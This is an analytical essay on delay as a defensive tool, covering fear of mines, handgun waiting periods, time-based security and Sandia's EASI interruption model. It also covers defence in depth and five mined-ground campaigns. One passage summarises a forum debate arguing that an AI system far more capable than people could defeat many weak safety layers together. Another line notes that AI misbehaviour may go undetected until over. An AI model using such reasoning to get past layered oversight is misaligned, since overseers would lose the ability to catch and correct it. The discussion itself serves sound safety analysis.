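Some of the fear in Korea was of American mines. Smith concluded from the Surgeon General's statistics that the Army's own defensive minefields caused more American mine casualties than the mines troops met while attacking or pursuing the enemy. An engineer officer reported that of 120,000 mines shipped to units, only 20,000 were recorded or still on hand. An army that loses track of its mines has to move carefully even on ground it controls. In one incident, a soldier set off a mine, and others who ran to help him set off more. Within minutes, American mines had killed or wounded sixteen men.

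Kolasinski found no earlier research that had measured the psychological effect of enemy anti-personnel mines on soldiers. In 1998 she emailed a survey to at least 3,468 people, mostly staff at the academy, without knowing how many had experience of mines. Ninety-nine replied, many of them writing about the Gulf War of 1991 or Vietnam. Most described some psychological reaction, usually fear, but some said that mines had affected them little. She concluded that mines typically slow and constrain a mission without stopping it. One respondent estimated that his unit's main task had taken twice as long.

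The survey is useful for showing what soldiers were afraid of, but it can't show how much time they lost, because it asked for impressions and people with vivid memories were probably more likely to answer. Soldiers complained that they didn't know where the mines were and couldn't fight back. One said that a minefield in Berlin had no psychological effect because everyone knew exactly where it was.

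The closest thing to a measurement is a story that Gullick told Kolasinski. During an exercise in Korea, he had 27 squads each clear a lane about 200 yards long through buried dummy mines. The average was about 75 minutes, but one squad, which had done excellently at everything else, took three hours. Its leaders had told the youngest soldiers that the mines were live, to make them take the training seriously. The squad kept well away from the mines it found, and it marked and cleared many places where there weren't any.

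The belief apparently delayed the squad by an hour and three quarters on the same task the others had. But this was only one squad, and Gullick hadn't planned the comparison, so part of the difference may have had other causes. The story also suggests that real minefields may take longer to clear than those in exercises, including the Eighth Army's rehearsals before El Alamein.

### Waiting periods for handguns

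Civilian laws provide better evidence, because legislators fix the length of a delay and officials count the deaths before and after. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) studied American laws that make buyers wait, typically for two to seven days, before they receive a handgun. The reasoning is that anger and suicidal impulses tend to pass, so a delay may outlast them. It may also outlast the opportunity for violence, and some people may decide not to buy a gun if they can't have it at once.

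The study covers every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. In that time 44 states (counting Washington, D.C.) had a waiting period at some point. Luca and colleagues compared how gun deaths changed in states that introduced one with how they changed elsewhere over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. Their model is, in simplified form,

log of the death rate = state + year + *β* × waiting period + *γ* × background check + other factors.

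The state term removes lasting differences between states, and the year term removes changes that affected the whole country equally. The other factors include income, poverty, alcohol consumption and age. The coefficient *β* measures the effect of the waiting period.

They then looked separately at 1990–98. In 1994 the federal Brady Act imposed a five-day wait, creating new waiting periods in 19 states. Those states hadn't chosen the wait, so it's less likely that some local change caused both the wait and the fall in deaths.

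| | Main model, 1977–2014 | Same years, with a separate trend for each state | Brady Act years, 1990–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun homicides | −17% | −12% | −17% |
| Other homicides | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Gun suicides | −7% | No clear change | −6% |
| Other suicides | No clear change | +5% (borderline) | No clear change |
| All suicides | −2% | No clear change | −4% (borderline) |

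Some of these percentages are converted from the logarithmic coefficients that Luca and colleagues published. "No clear change" means that the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The main estimate for gun homicides is uncertain, with a standard error that implies a plausible range of about 5 to 28 per cent. A 17 per cent reduction would mean that the 17 jurisdictions with waiting periods in 2014 were avoiding roughly 750 gun homicides a year.

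Non-gun homicides did not clearly rise, so would-be killers apparently did not switch to other weapons. The effect on gun homicides is smaller but remains when the analysis allows each state its own long-term trend.

Several details in the study's tables weaken the case. The Brady Act brought in background checks along with the waiting period. When the model for those years leaves out background checks, the estimated fall in gun homicides is about 10 per cent and no longer distinguishable from zero. Separating the effects of the two measures depends on the states that had only one of them for all or part of the period. Luca and colleagues also classified 16 states differently from an earlier study of the same law, and they say the corrections partly explain why they find a clear effect on homicides. In the longer data set, however, including background checks makes almost no difference.

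The timing of the decline is another weak point. Gun homicides were about 4 per cent below the comparison level two years before a waiting period began, and about 7 per cent below it one year before. Neither gap is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the gap was about 16 per cent a year after the law. Luca and colleagues read this as support for their conclusion, but some of the decline may have started before the law. The effect is also smaller when every state counts equally instead of by population, which suggests that large states such as Pennsylvania and Florida contribute much of it. Luca and colleagues also acknowledge that policing or the drug trade may have changed at different times in different states.

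Even if waiting periods do reduce homicides, we can't tell why from state death totals. Nobody followed individual buyers to see whether they calmed down, lost their opportunity or never ordered a gun. Fading intent is a plausible explanation, but the study only tests the law's effect.

### Restricting access to the means of suicide

Policies that restrict access to the means of suicide also rely on the fact that a crisis can pass. If a dangerous item is harder to get during the crisis, the person has more time to recover or get help. A waiting period is a short restriction of this kind, so Luca and colleagues' results for suicide partially test the idea.

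The results for suicide are less certain than those for homicide. In the main model, both gun suicides and total suicides fell. When the model allows each state its own trend, there is no clear fall in either, and there are signs that suicides by other methods rose. State trends can absorb a real effect that builds up slowly, so this doesn't prove that waiting periods fail to prevent suicides. But it is unclear whether the delay prevented deaths or partly changed the method, so total suicides are the fairest measure of such a policy.

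A waiting period is also a weak version of the policy because it doesn't affect guns that people already own, so its results may understate the effect of a longer or broader restriction.

### Why a committed opponent is different

Some people planning harm lose the intent while they are delayed, and a delay prevents more harm this way when intent fades quickly. As an invented example, suppose a fifth of the people planning some harm are acting on impulse, and half of those remaining give up each day. The others have a settled purpose, and half of those remaining give up each year.

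| Length of delay | Impulsive people who give up | Settled people who give up | Share of all planned harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 97% | 1% | 20% |
| 10 days | 99.9% | 2% | 21% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the impulsive fifth of the population. Doubling the delay adds only about one percentage point, because nearly all the impulsive people have already given up. A short delay can do a lot of good where many people are impulsive, and a casual misuser of an AI model may also give up after a few refusals. The population average doesn't apply to a single determined opponent, against whom a five-day delay prevents almost nothing unless someone else uses the time.

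A committed opponent can also plan around a delay he knows about. Someone who wants a handgun on a particular date can order it a week early. An army that expects mines can bring more engineers and start sooner, unless it is as short of time as Rommel was at Kasserine. Hidden or unpredictable obstacles have one advantage over a fixed wait, which is that the attacker doesn't know how much extra time to allow.

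Organisations are harder to discourage than individuals. If one soldier refuses to cross a field, his commander can send another or threaten the first, as Gullick's remark about the pistol implies. Fear can still slow an organisation if it affects the people in charge. One officer told Kolasinski that senior leaders feared mines more, partly because of their experience, and that missions shrank because these leaders adopted rules that traded efficiency for safety. An attacker that uses software has fewer people who might hesitate, but someone still has to decide that the attack is worth continuing.

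## How detection and response turn delay into prevention

A committed opponent will usually outlast a delay, but the delay can still prevent the harm if a defender notices the attack and steps in before it succeeds. Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, turned this into a rule that he calls time-based security. A defence is good enough if

*P* > *D* + *R*.

*P* is the protection time, or how long the barriers delay the attacker. *D* is the time until someone or something detects the attack, and *R* is the response time.

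Schwartau's example is a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window. A hammer gets through the glass instantly, so *P* is zero. Sensors pick up the noise within a second. The alarm system then takes 20 seconds to dial the police, who take 20 seconds to check the call and another 20 to send a car. The drive takes one to four minutes, so the police arrive two to five minutes after the window breaks. Careful robbers leave after two minutes. When *P* is zero, the robbers have *D* + *R* to take jewellery, and Schwartau calls this time the shop's exposure. A window that held for three minutes would save the jewellery if the police car were close, but not if it were four minutes away.

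For computer networks, Schwartau recommends assuming that *P* is zero, since nobody can measure how long a network's protections will hold. Suppose software detects an intruder in ten seconds. He allows two minutes to notify someone, five minutes for that person to reach a computer and two minutes to fix the problem, so the network is exposed for 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He adds that notification sometimes takes as long as 64 hours, from five on a Friday afternoon to nine on Monday morning. In Times Higher Education, Schwartau argued that defenders should speed up detection and reaction so that they depend less on protection. Assuming zero is prudent for estimating how much an owner could lose, but it is too strict for deciding what to build, because it treats every barrier of unknown strength as worthless, including one that would delay most intruders for an hour.

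Even instant detection can be useless if the response is slow. Early on 17 February 2014, a pilot hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight and told ground control. The plane landed in Geneva at 6.02 without an escort from the Swiss Air Force, which did not fly before eight on weekdays.

*D* drops out of the rule when defenders are making repairs anyway, and the barrier then only has to last until they finish.

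### Adding chance to the rule

Schwartau's rule uses a single figure for each time, but real attackers and real guards are sometimes fast and sometimes slow, and sensors miss things. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a method for nuclear sites that takes this into account. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, introduced it as the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, and it is simple enough for a pocket calculator. For a single sensor,

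chance of interruption = chance of detection × chance of communication × chance that *T* > *R*.

Communication means that the alarm reaches the guards. *T* is the time the attacker still needs at the moment of detection, and *R* is again the response time. EASI assumes that *T* and *R* are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Their difference then follows one too, so

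chance that *T* > *R* = Φ((*μ*<sub>T</sub> − *μ*<sub>R</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>T</sub>² + *σ*<sub>R</sub>²)).

Here *μ* is a mean, *σ* is a standard deviation (a measure of spread), and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The mean of *T* is the sum of the mean times of the attacker's remaining tasks. If the task times are independent, *σ*<sub>T</sub>² is the sum of their squared standard deviations.

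Suppose an attacker has to get through three barriers, which take 2, 5 and 10 minutes on average, and the guards take an average of 12 minutes to arrive. Each time has a standard deviation of 30 per cent of its mean, and detection and communication are certain. If a sensor goes off when the attacker reaches the first barrier, he has an average of 17 minutes of work left, 5 more than the guards need. The combined standard deviation is √(0.6² + 1.5² + 3² + 3.6²), or 4.96 minutes. The chance that the guards interrupt him is therefore Φ(5 / 4.96), or 84 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other arrangements.

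| Point of detection | Change to the defence | Attacker's remaining time | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first barrier | None | 17 minutes | 84% |
| After the first barrier | None | 15 minutes | 73% |
| After the second barrier | None | 10 minutes | 33% |
| After the second barrier | Extra 5-minute barrier after the sensor | 15 minutes | 73% |
| After the second barrier | Extra 5-minute barrier before the sensor | 10 minutes | 33% |
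| After the second barrier | Response cut from 12 to 7 minutes | 10 minutes | 79% |

An extra barrier behind the sensor raises the chance by 40 percentage points. The same barrier in front of the sensor doesn't raise it at all, because the attacker only spends five more minutes unnoticed. In Schwartau's terms, it adds five minutes to both *P* and *D*. Cutting five minutes from the response helps slightly more than adding a barrier behind the sensor, because in this example a shorter response also varies less.

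The 84 per cent figure depends on generous assumptions. If the sensor detected only 60 per cent of attackers and the alarm got through 90 per cent of the time, the chance would fall to 46 per cent. The barrier times may also not be independent, since an attacker with good tools will probably be quick at all three barriers. If his times rose and fell together, the chance with early detection would be 79 per cent instead of 84.

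According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from a training course, a defence works only if the guards interrupt the attacker and then capture, kill or drive him off. Its effectiveness is the chance of interruption multiplied by the chance that the guards then succeed. If the chance of interruption were 84 per cent and the guards won 80 per cent of their fights, the defence would be about 67 per cent effective.

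Good estimates of how long a barrier delays an attacker are hard to get. Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, write that analysts traditionally added up a delay for each barrier, with little regard to uncertainty, fatigue or stress. To be safe, the analysts assumed a highly capable attacker, and the resulting defences were too expensive for many sites. Rivera and colleagues propose combining the few available tests with expert judgement to estimate a range of delays. The range shows the uncertainty, but with so few tests, it still depends heavily on the experts' judgement.

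### The critical detection point

The critical detection point is the last point on an attacker's path where detection still leaves enough time for the response. In the example, it lies between the first and second barriers, where the attacker has 15 minutes of work left and the guards need 12 minutes to respond. After the second barrier, the attacker has only 10 minutes of work left, so a sensor there usually brings the guards too late.

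The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) states in a handbook that attackers can eventually defeat every barrier, and it counts only the delay after first detection as help to the response. Defenders who cover a minefield with fire are already watching it and can respond at once, so even a short halt helps them. Sometimes nobody notices an attack, or an AI system's misbehaviour, until it is over, and then a longer delay doesn't help the response.

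*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) works through an attack by a saboteur at a nuclear site. He gets through a fence and crosses open ground, where a television camera has a 30 per cent chance of detecting him. He then breaks through a locked outer door, walks along a corridor and breaks through a locked inner door. Each door has a sensor that is 97 per cent reliable but goes off only once he is through. The guards need about 4 minutes to respond, and each alarm has a 90 per cent chance of reaching them.

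| Sensor | Chance of detection | Saboteur's remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 30% | 7.6 minutes |
| Outer door | 97% | 3.6 minutes |
| Inner door | 97% | 0.1 minutes |

The critical detection point is the camera, which is by far the least reliable of the three sensors. An alarm from the camera comes early enough almost every time. An alarm from the outer door does so about 13 per cent of the time, when the guards are unusually fast or the saboteur is unusually slow. The inner door's alarm comes six seconds before he reaches his target and is practically useless. The chance of interruption is therefore

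0.3 × 0.9 + (1 − 0.3 × 0.9) × 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.13 ≈ 0.35.

The camera contributes 27 percentage points to the total of 35 per cent, and the outer door about 8. The site could raise this total without delaying the saboteur any longer. A camera with an 80 per cent chance of revealing the saboteur would raise it to 75 per cent. If the site instead kept the old camera and cut the response from 4 minutes to 2, the critical detection point would move to the outer door, and the total would rise to 91 per cent.

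An attacker who knows where the critical detection point is has good reason to move quietly before it and quickly after it. He can also choose another way in, so Sandia's course rates a site by its most vulnerable path. A stronger barrier on one path does not improve the rating if another path is weaker.

### Safes, passwords and the work factor

To apply any of these rules, defenders need to know roughly how long a barrier will last. Underwriters' Laboratories, an American testing company, defines ratings in minutes for safes. The blog post *Where in the World is Winn Schwartau?* (2005) compares these ratings to time-based security. An owner can compare a safe's rating with the time it would take to detect a break-in and respond. A safe that lasts 30 minutes is adequate if a guard checks it every 15 minutes and the police arrive within 10 minutes of his call, but not if it is in an office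 that stands empty all weekend.

The nearest equivalent in computing is the work factor, the amount of effort an attacker needs to get past a protection. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it as a principle that applies only imperfectly to computers. The principle works well for guessing. A password of four lower-case letters has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Trying them all takes a little over five days at one guess per second, but less than half a second at a million guesses per second. The defender can therefore calculate the delay from the work factor only if they also know how fast the attacker works.

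Smith (2012), reviewing the 1975 principles, explains that Saltzer and Schroeder had doubts because attackers at the time often broke into computers by exploiting flaws, which didn't seem to involve systematic trial and error. A longer password doesn't stop someone who has found a way around the password check. Smith says security specialists have since learned enough about other kinds of flaw to apply work factors more widely, but that the work factors for different weaknesses are often impossible to compare directly. Guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable computer are both searches, but they take very different kinds of effort. Estimates of how long a computer system will hold out are therefore much weaker evidence than a safe's rating.

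Saltzer and Schroeder had similar doubts about keeping records of break-ins, because an intruder who can alter data may also alter the record. In Schwartau's terms, an intruder who erases the record lengthens *D*, perhaps indefinitely. Smith reports that such records are now essential to secure systems.

### When several weak barriers add up

A defender who can't afford one strong barrier may build several weak ones. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a U.S. military handbook, calculates the total delay by adding up the time an attacker spends, after detection, getting through each barrier and moving between them. This is correct if he has to deal with each barrier separately. But in the earlier example, a cutting tool that gets through any of the three barriers in a minute would reduce his work from 17 minutes to 3. The chance of interrupting him would fall from 84 per cent to less than 1 per cent, even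 if he were detected at the start.

Sensors can also fail together. Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis Subgroup* (2011), a training exercise, combines sensors by multiplying their chances of missing the attacker. Two sensors that each miss half of all attackers would together miss a quarter if they fail independently, but still miss half if the same trick fools both.

The EASI formula also assumes that each alarm's chance of reaching the guards is independent of the others. In another of Bennett and Sasser's examples, a thief has to get in and out past five sensors, and the guards arrive in about two minutes. Each alarm has only a 90 per cent chance of reaching the guards, but the formula gives a 98 per cent chance of interruption. That is possible if the alarms travel by separate routes. If they all depend on one telephone line that is out of order a tenth of the time, the chance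 of interruption can't be higher than 90 per cent, however many sensors the site adds.

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that an attacker has to defeat more than one. Smith says the layers should be independent, and the IAEA says that ideally each should require a different tactic to defeat. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) asks when spreading resources over many layers is a mistake. He accepts that a weak layer can delay an attacker, reveal the attack and use up the attacker's resources. His main objection is that a capable attacker may get through any number of layers below a certain strength with very little extra effort. His example is government hackers, who can use flaws that nobody else knows about. Consumer firewalls, antivirus programs and access controls won't stop them, however many the defender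 installs, so he would prefer a single highly secure layer.

OscarD also argues that each added layer makes a system harder to understand and gives attackers more interactions to exploit. Spreading resources across many layers can take them away from a much better option. He suggests that early in the Covid pandemic, faster vaccine testing may have been a better investment than many separate measures such as masks and contact tracing.

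Chris Leong replied the next day that weak layers are like a line of six children in front of a tank, and that nobody should call that defence in depth. He was partly objecting to OscarD's use of the term, but his comparison also illustrates that six barriers together add almost no delay if each one barely slows the attacker.

Another commenter, zeshen, disagreed with OscarD's framing of the choice. Zeshen wrote that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a very good one can fail, and that this doesn't justify making either barrier weaker. OscarD answered that resources are limited, so defenders have to choose between a few strong layers and a larger number of weaker ones. Both are right about different decisions, since an extra independent layer helps if adding it takes no resources from anything else, but defenders with fixed resources do have to choose.

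That choice should depend on how likely one method is to defeat all the weak layers. Suppose the same money buys either one 15-minute barrier or three 5-minute barriers, with detection at the start and the same 12-minute response and 30 per cent standard deviations as before. The chance of interruption is 70 per cent with the single barrier and 75 per cent with the three, because unusually fast and slow times across the three partly cancel out. But some attackers may have a tool that gets through each weak barrier in a minute and doesn't work on the strong one. The three barriers are then the better choice only if fewer than about 7 per cent of attackers have the tool.

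OscarD thinks that in AI, the opponent will often be a government or an AI system far more capable than people, so many weak layers are more likely to fail together. He would rather have one strong argument that such a system is safe than many weak ones, and he worries that researchers might build lots of minor defences because the main problem of alignment seems too hard. But he concedes that strong arguments are hard to find and may contain unnoticed errors. He also thinks layers with little in common could still be very useful, even if each is only a modest obstacle to the attacker.

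## What mined ground achieved in five campaigns

Armies relied on large numbers of mines at Alam Halfa in 1942, at Kursk in 1943, in the Falkland Islands in 1982, in Kuwait in 1991 and in southern Ukraine in 2023. To judge what the mines achieved, we need to know how hastily the defender laid them, how long they delayed the attacker, whether the defender used the delay, and what else could explain the result.

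Large minefields are seldom hasty, because digging in mines takes a lot of work. In *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Brigadier Patrick Blagden, a British engineer officer, writes that thirty men could lay about 50 mines an hour by hand, and a mechanical layer about 200. At the manual rate, ten teams of thirty would need thirty ten-hour days to lay 150,000 mines, the number Rommel thought he had met at Alam Halfa. Troops can work faster if they are less careful. At Anzio in Italy in 1944, according to Roy and Friesen, an American platoon planted 2,643 mines in 240 man-hours, more than six times Blagden's rate per man. The Allies placed many of their mines there haphazardly and kept poor records.

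### Alam Halfa, 1942

By late August 1942 Rommel had chased the British to El Alamein, where the sea and the impassable Qattara Depression left him no open flank. British supplies were growing faster than his own, so he planned a last quick breakthrough at the southern end of the line. *Land Mine Warfare* (Anderson, 1987), an essay by a U.S. Army colonel, reports that Rommel wanted his tanks to be about 30 miles behind the British front by dawn and to turn north before the British could react.

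The British had used the summer's pause in the fighting to lay two belts of mines in the sector, code-named January and February, but Rommel's scouts had reported few mines there. Each belt was about 300 metres deep, with two to six kilometres between them, and light armoured forces and artillery covered both. Rommel attacked shortly before midnight on 30 August. German engineers worked under heavy shellfire and often needed three attempts to open a lane. They didn't clear the first belt until 4.30 in the morning, and at dawn the leading troops were only 8 miles from their starting line.

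These distances give a rough idea of the time lost. If dawn came six hours after the start, the plan required an average speed of five miles an hour. At that speed, the remaining 22 miles would have taken about four and a half hours. The mines and the shellfire together caused that delay.

Bernard Montgomery, the Eighth Army's new commander, had guessed Rommel's intentions and already had his armour waiting on the Alam Halfa ridge, so the British didn't need the time to bring up their tanks. The delay was useful mainly because Rommel lost the element of surprise. He considered calling off the attack, then settled for a shorter turn to the north, which led his tanks straight to the ridge. He gave up after another day of fighting.

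Anderson concludes that Rommel's plan "was wrecked in its execution upon two defended minefields", though he accepts that air power may have been decisive. Rommel was also almost out of fuel. Montgomery's tanks were on the ridge before the battle began, so Rommel might have lost even if he had arrived on time.

The same two belts then delayed the British. Rommel's troops still held them in October, when the 7th Armoured Division tried to open four lanes through both belts in one night. By morning it had two lanes through January and none through February, and had lost more than 200 men. The defenders had scattered a few mines in front of the first belt, so the British flail tanks started beating the ground too early and spent longer under fire. The defenders laid extra mines behind February before the second night's attack. Some British tanks that got through the belt ran onto them, and the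 division withdrew. The troops who stayed in that sector needed another five days to get through January, February and a third belt eight miles farther back.

A few mines laid in a day or less were therefore useful when they supplemented belts that had taken weeks to build. The defenders' anti-tank guns behind the belts also destroyed tanks that got past the mines.

### Kursk, 1943

Germany attacked the Soviet salient around Kursk on 5 July 1943. The Soviets had expected the attack since spring and spent about three months preparing. Roy and Friesen report that the Soviets laid over a million mines and put up 500 miles of barbed wire. The front averaged 2,400 anti-tank and 2,700 anti-personnel mines per mile, or 1.5 and 1.7 per metre. A lane eight yards wide would contain about eleven anti-tank and twelve anti-personnel mines, compared with seven mines in a typical deliberate German field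 in Africa.

According to Roy and Friesen, the mines gave the Soviets "vital time" to rush reinforcements to the sectors where a German breakthrough was most likely. This is the clearest example in the five campaigns of a defender using a delay to respond. But they don't say how many hours the mines gained, or how much later the reinforcements would have arrived without them.

Soviet engineers also laid mines during the battle. Mobile detachments waited behind the front with a stock of mines and laid them in the path of the German tanks once they knew which way the tanks were heading. This hasty mining needed far fewer mines than covering the whole front in advance. If an attacker could come anywhere along 20 miles of front, mining all of it at the average density at Kursk would take 48,000 anti-tank mines. Engineers who waited until they knew which two miles the attacker would cross would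 need only 4,800.

The engineers then have to finish before the tanks arrive. At the rate the platoon at Anzio laid mines, 4,800 would take about 440 man-hours, so a hundred engineers would need nearly four and a half hours. Deliberate belts farther forward can delay the tanks that long. The method also requires observers to report the attacker's direction and engineers who can move faster than he does.

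The German offensive stalled within about two weeks, and mines were only one reason. The Soviets had also prepared several defensive lines with large numbers of anti-tank guns, and they had strong tank reserves. They knew roughly where the Germans would attack, which helped them place their guns and mines.

### The Falklands, 1982

After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, its engineers mined the beaches near Stanley, the capital, where they expected the British to land. They had several weeks, and Roy and Friesen describe these minefields as competently laid and recorded. But the British landed at San Carlos, on the far side of the island, and advanced overland toward Stanley. The Argentines then hurriedly laid more mines on the inland approaches.

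Estimates of the total differ. Anderson, using Argentine documents, writes that Argentina shipped 45,000 mines to the islands and laid about half of them. Roy and Friesen cite an estimate of at least 15,000. Most were anti-personnel mines in both counts.

The hasty inland fields achieved little. Anderson writes that they were shallow and badly placed, and that the defenders didn't always cover them with fire. The British went around some and attacked straight through others with relatively few casualties. Near Mount Harriet they discovered a field only when a mine injured a marine on patrol, and they had to clear a path before resuming their attack. Roy and Friesen call the delays minor, but neither their study nor Anderson's gives the length of any delay in the campaign.

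The Argentines also made poor use of what time they gained. They patrolled too little to stop British engineers from clearing lanes quickly. Roy and Friesen quote one assessment suggesting that more patrols and covering fire might have made a significant difference, because detectors couldn't find the plastic mines and the British had to remove them by hand.

The beach minefields, which nobody attacked, may have delayed the British more than the minefields they crossed. If the British landed at San Carlos partly because of the mines near Stanley, those mines were partly responsible for the long march over difficult ground that followed. But the British had other reasons to land far from the main Argentine garrison, and neither Anderson nor Roy and Friesen show that mines determined the choice of landing site.

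### Kuwait, 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and had about half a year to fortify it. Roy and Friesen cite reports that Iraqi troops laid more than 500,000 mines. Iraq wanted to slow the American-led Coalition and channel it into areas where artillery could hit it and armoured reserves could counterattack. This was a deliberate defence on the scale of El Alamein, and it failed. The Coalition's ground attack in February 1991 lasted about a hundred hours, and Roy and Friesen conclude that the mines "failed to slow, much less stop" it.

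They give several reasons. The Coalition had surveyed the minefields and found weak points in their layout. Weeks of bombing had worn down the Iraqi units that should have covered the minefields, and those units rarely patrolled. Coalition troops had ploughs, rollers and explosive charges, and months to practise with them. They mostly breached the minefields without being under fire. Blagden adds that the troops could go around most of the mined areas.

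Neither Blagden nor Roy and Friesen say how many hours the Coalition lost to the mines. But before it attacked, the Coalition had to retrain troops and improvise equipment to deal with them. This preparation required no extra effort from the Iraqis, but it gained them little, since the Coalition was building up its forces anyway and the Iraqis were under air attack during the same weeks.

The Coalition also laid hasty minefields. American forces used about 118,000 mines that destroyed themselves after a set time, according to *Military Operations*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress. The Defense Department gave the auditors no information on what these mines did to the enemy. According to Blagden, aircraft dropped mines to close the gaps through which Iraqi troops were retreating, but a significant part of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, escaped. *Lessons Learned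 Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, published by the Washington watchdog group POGO, calls the usefulness of mines in that war unclear.

### Southern Ukraine, 2023

In June 2023 Ukrainian brigades attacked south in the Zaporizhzhia region, towards the town of Tokmak. Russian troops had spent the previous winter and spring building lines of trenches, tank ditches and minefields there, so most of the mines had been planned and laid in advance. During the offensive the Russians also fired rockets that scattered new mines, sometimes in lanes that Ukrainian engineers had just cleared.

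In the first week, minefields south of Orikhiv stopped Ukrainian columns equipped with modern Western tanks and infantry vehicles while Russian artillery and helicopters fired on them. The Ukrainians then relied more on small groups of infantry and on engineers clearing mines by hand. They took Robotyne, a village roughly 10 kilometres from their starting line, in late August. They had advanced less than a kilometre a week on average, and they never reached Tokmak.

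Russia used its artillery, drones and helicopters to attack vehicles that had stopped in front of the mines. In August, it also used the delay to move airborne troops from other parts of the front to the Robotyne area.

The whole advance took twelve weeks, but the mines account for an unknown share of that time. Ukraine attacked without control of the air, with several newly formed brigades and too few breaching vehicles. Drones also made it very hard to gather a large force unseen. Each of these problems would have slowed the offensive even without mines.

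### Haste, fire and delay

| Campaign | How the defender laid the mines | Fire on the attackers | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alam Halfa | Over several weeks | Heavy | About four and a half hours, from mines and fire together |
| Kursk | Over about three months, with more during the battle | Heavy | Unknown, but enough to help reinforcements arrive |
| Falklands, inland fields | In haste | Patchy | Unknown, apparently little |
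| Kuwait | Over about six months | Weak | Unknown, apparently little |
| Southern Ukraine | Over winter and spring, with more during the battle | Heavy | Unknown share of a twelve-week advance |

Whether defenders covered the mines with fire explains the results better than whether they laid them in haste. Hasty fields in the Falklands and deliberate ones in Kuwait both achieved little. Attackers lost a lot of time in the three campaigns where defenders fired on them as they tried to get through. Hasty mines seem to have helped at Kursk, in Ukraine and behind the February belt because deliberate fields had already slowed the attacker and guns covered the ground.

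A delay can also be useful because of when it ends. In Mahoney's account, the Sherwood Rangers, a British tank unit, attacked at El Alamein in October 1942. Engineers opened lanes through the first mine belt by 4.30 in the morning, but German outposts and artillery kept them from clearing the second until 6. In that hour and a half it had become light, so the tanks drove into the new lanes in full view of a line of anti-tank guns. The guns hit six tanks in the lanes within five minutes. The others tried to push out through the mines, but soon sixteen tanks were burning, and the unit withdrew.

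### The dispute over military value

In the 1990s governments argued over whether to ban anti-personnel mines. Supporters of a ban said the mines did little for the armies that used them, while many officers called them indispensable.

Blagden's study supports a ban. He considered 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines played a major role in the outcome. He concluded that they had, at best, marginal tactical value under demanding conditions. The Red Cross had called for a ban in 1994, two years before it published the study, so it had a position to defend. But serving and retired officers from several countries agreed unanimously on the conclusions at a meeting. Blagden also complained, fairly, that defence ministries called these mines essential without offering studies of their performance in combat.

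Blagden's test is too demanding for a delaying defence, though. He asked whether mines had helped decide a war, and hardly any weapon with a local effect would pass. Mines that hold up a tank division for four hours may do what the defender wanted and still not change who wins. Blagden also writes that mines delay an advance but have never stopped a determined enemy, which is consistent with using them to buy time.

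Roy and Friesen's findings were more mixed. They found that anti-personnel mines didn't win wars and that other weapons could often do the same job as well or better. They also found that these mines made movement difficult for small units and affected the pace of operations, especially in combination with anti-tank mines.

American officers have been more favourable. Anderson credits well-placed mines with decisive results, and one of his examples is the Golan Heights in 1973, where 177 Israeli tanks held off a far larger Syrian force. The Israelis had dug a tank ditch, laid mines on both sides of it, and covered it with accurate fire. Roy and Friesen agree that the mines were useful there but report that the ditches and other barriers mattered more. Since the Syrians met the mines, the ditch and the guns in the same place, the battle can't show which delayed them most.

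The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative American think tank arguing that the United States should keep its anti-personnel mines, made the stronger claim that such mines had been crucial in blunting Russia's assault on Ukraine. It wrote this in August 2022, so the claim can't be evidence about the minefields that held up Ukraine's own offensive a year later.

### Anti-tank and anti-personnel mines

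Considering anti-personnel and anti-tank mines separately resolves part of this disagreement. Blagden argued against anti-personnel mines, but he accepted that anti-tank minefields had been significant obstacles in the Second World War because they took so much effort to breach. Most of the strongest examples of delay, including El Alamein, involve tanks and trucks. Vannoy, in a popular history of German mines, reports that mines caused 2.5 per cent of the U.S. Army's combat deaths in Europe by 1945 but 20.7 per cent of its tank losses.

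Like the Chinese in Korea, the Soviet army sometimes crossed minefields by accepting the casualties. Eisenhower recalled Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet commander, telling him that the infantry attacked as if the mines weren't there. Zhukov expected to lose no more men to mines than he would have lost to machine guns and artillery if the Germans had held the ground with troops. The infantry were too light to set off anti-tank mines, and once they had secured the far side, engineers cleared lanes for the vehicles. Only the anti-tank mines caused much delay, because the vehicles had to wait for these lanes.

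Mahoney used the October battle of El Alamein to test what minefields can do without anti-personnel mines. Rommel wanted one anti-personnel mine for every three anti-tank mines, but fewer than 14,000 of his roughly 500,000 mines, about 3 per cent, were anti-personnel. The minefields still broke up British tank formations and steered them in front of guns. Mahoney concluded that an American ban on older anti-personnel mines would do little harm to the Army's ability to obstruct an enemy, partly because the ban let the Army keep its self-destructing ones. His monograph is therefore a defence of minefields more than of anti-personnel mines.

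Mahoney's figures are weaker evidence than they look. The British lost 500 of their 1,029 tanks in the battle, or 49 per cent, but only 7 per cent of their men, which he takes as a sign that the minefields were much harder on tanks than on infantry. But the figures include losses to guns, and he has no comparable battle in which the same army faced more anti-personnel mines. He credits mines with some of the losses to guns by assuming that those losses rise with the disruption mines cause. That is plausible, but it can't be tested with evidence from this battle.

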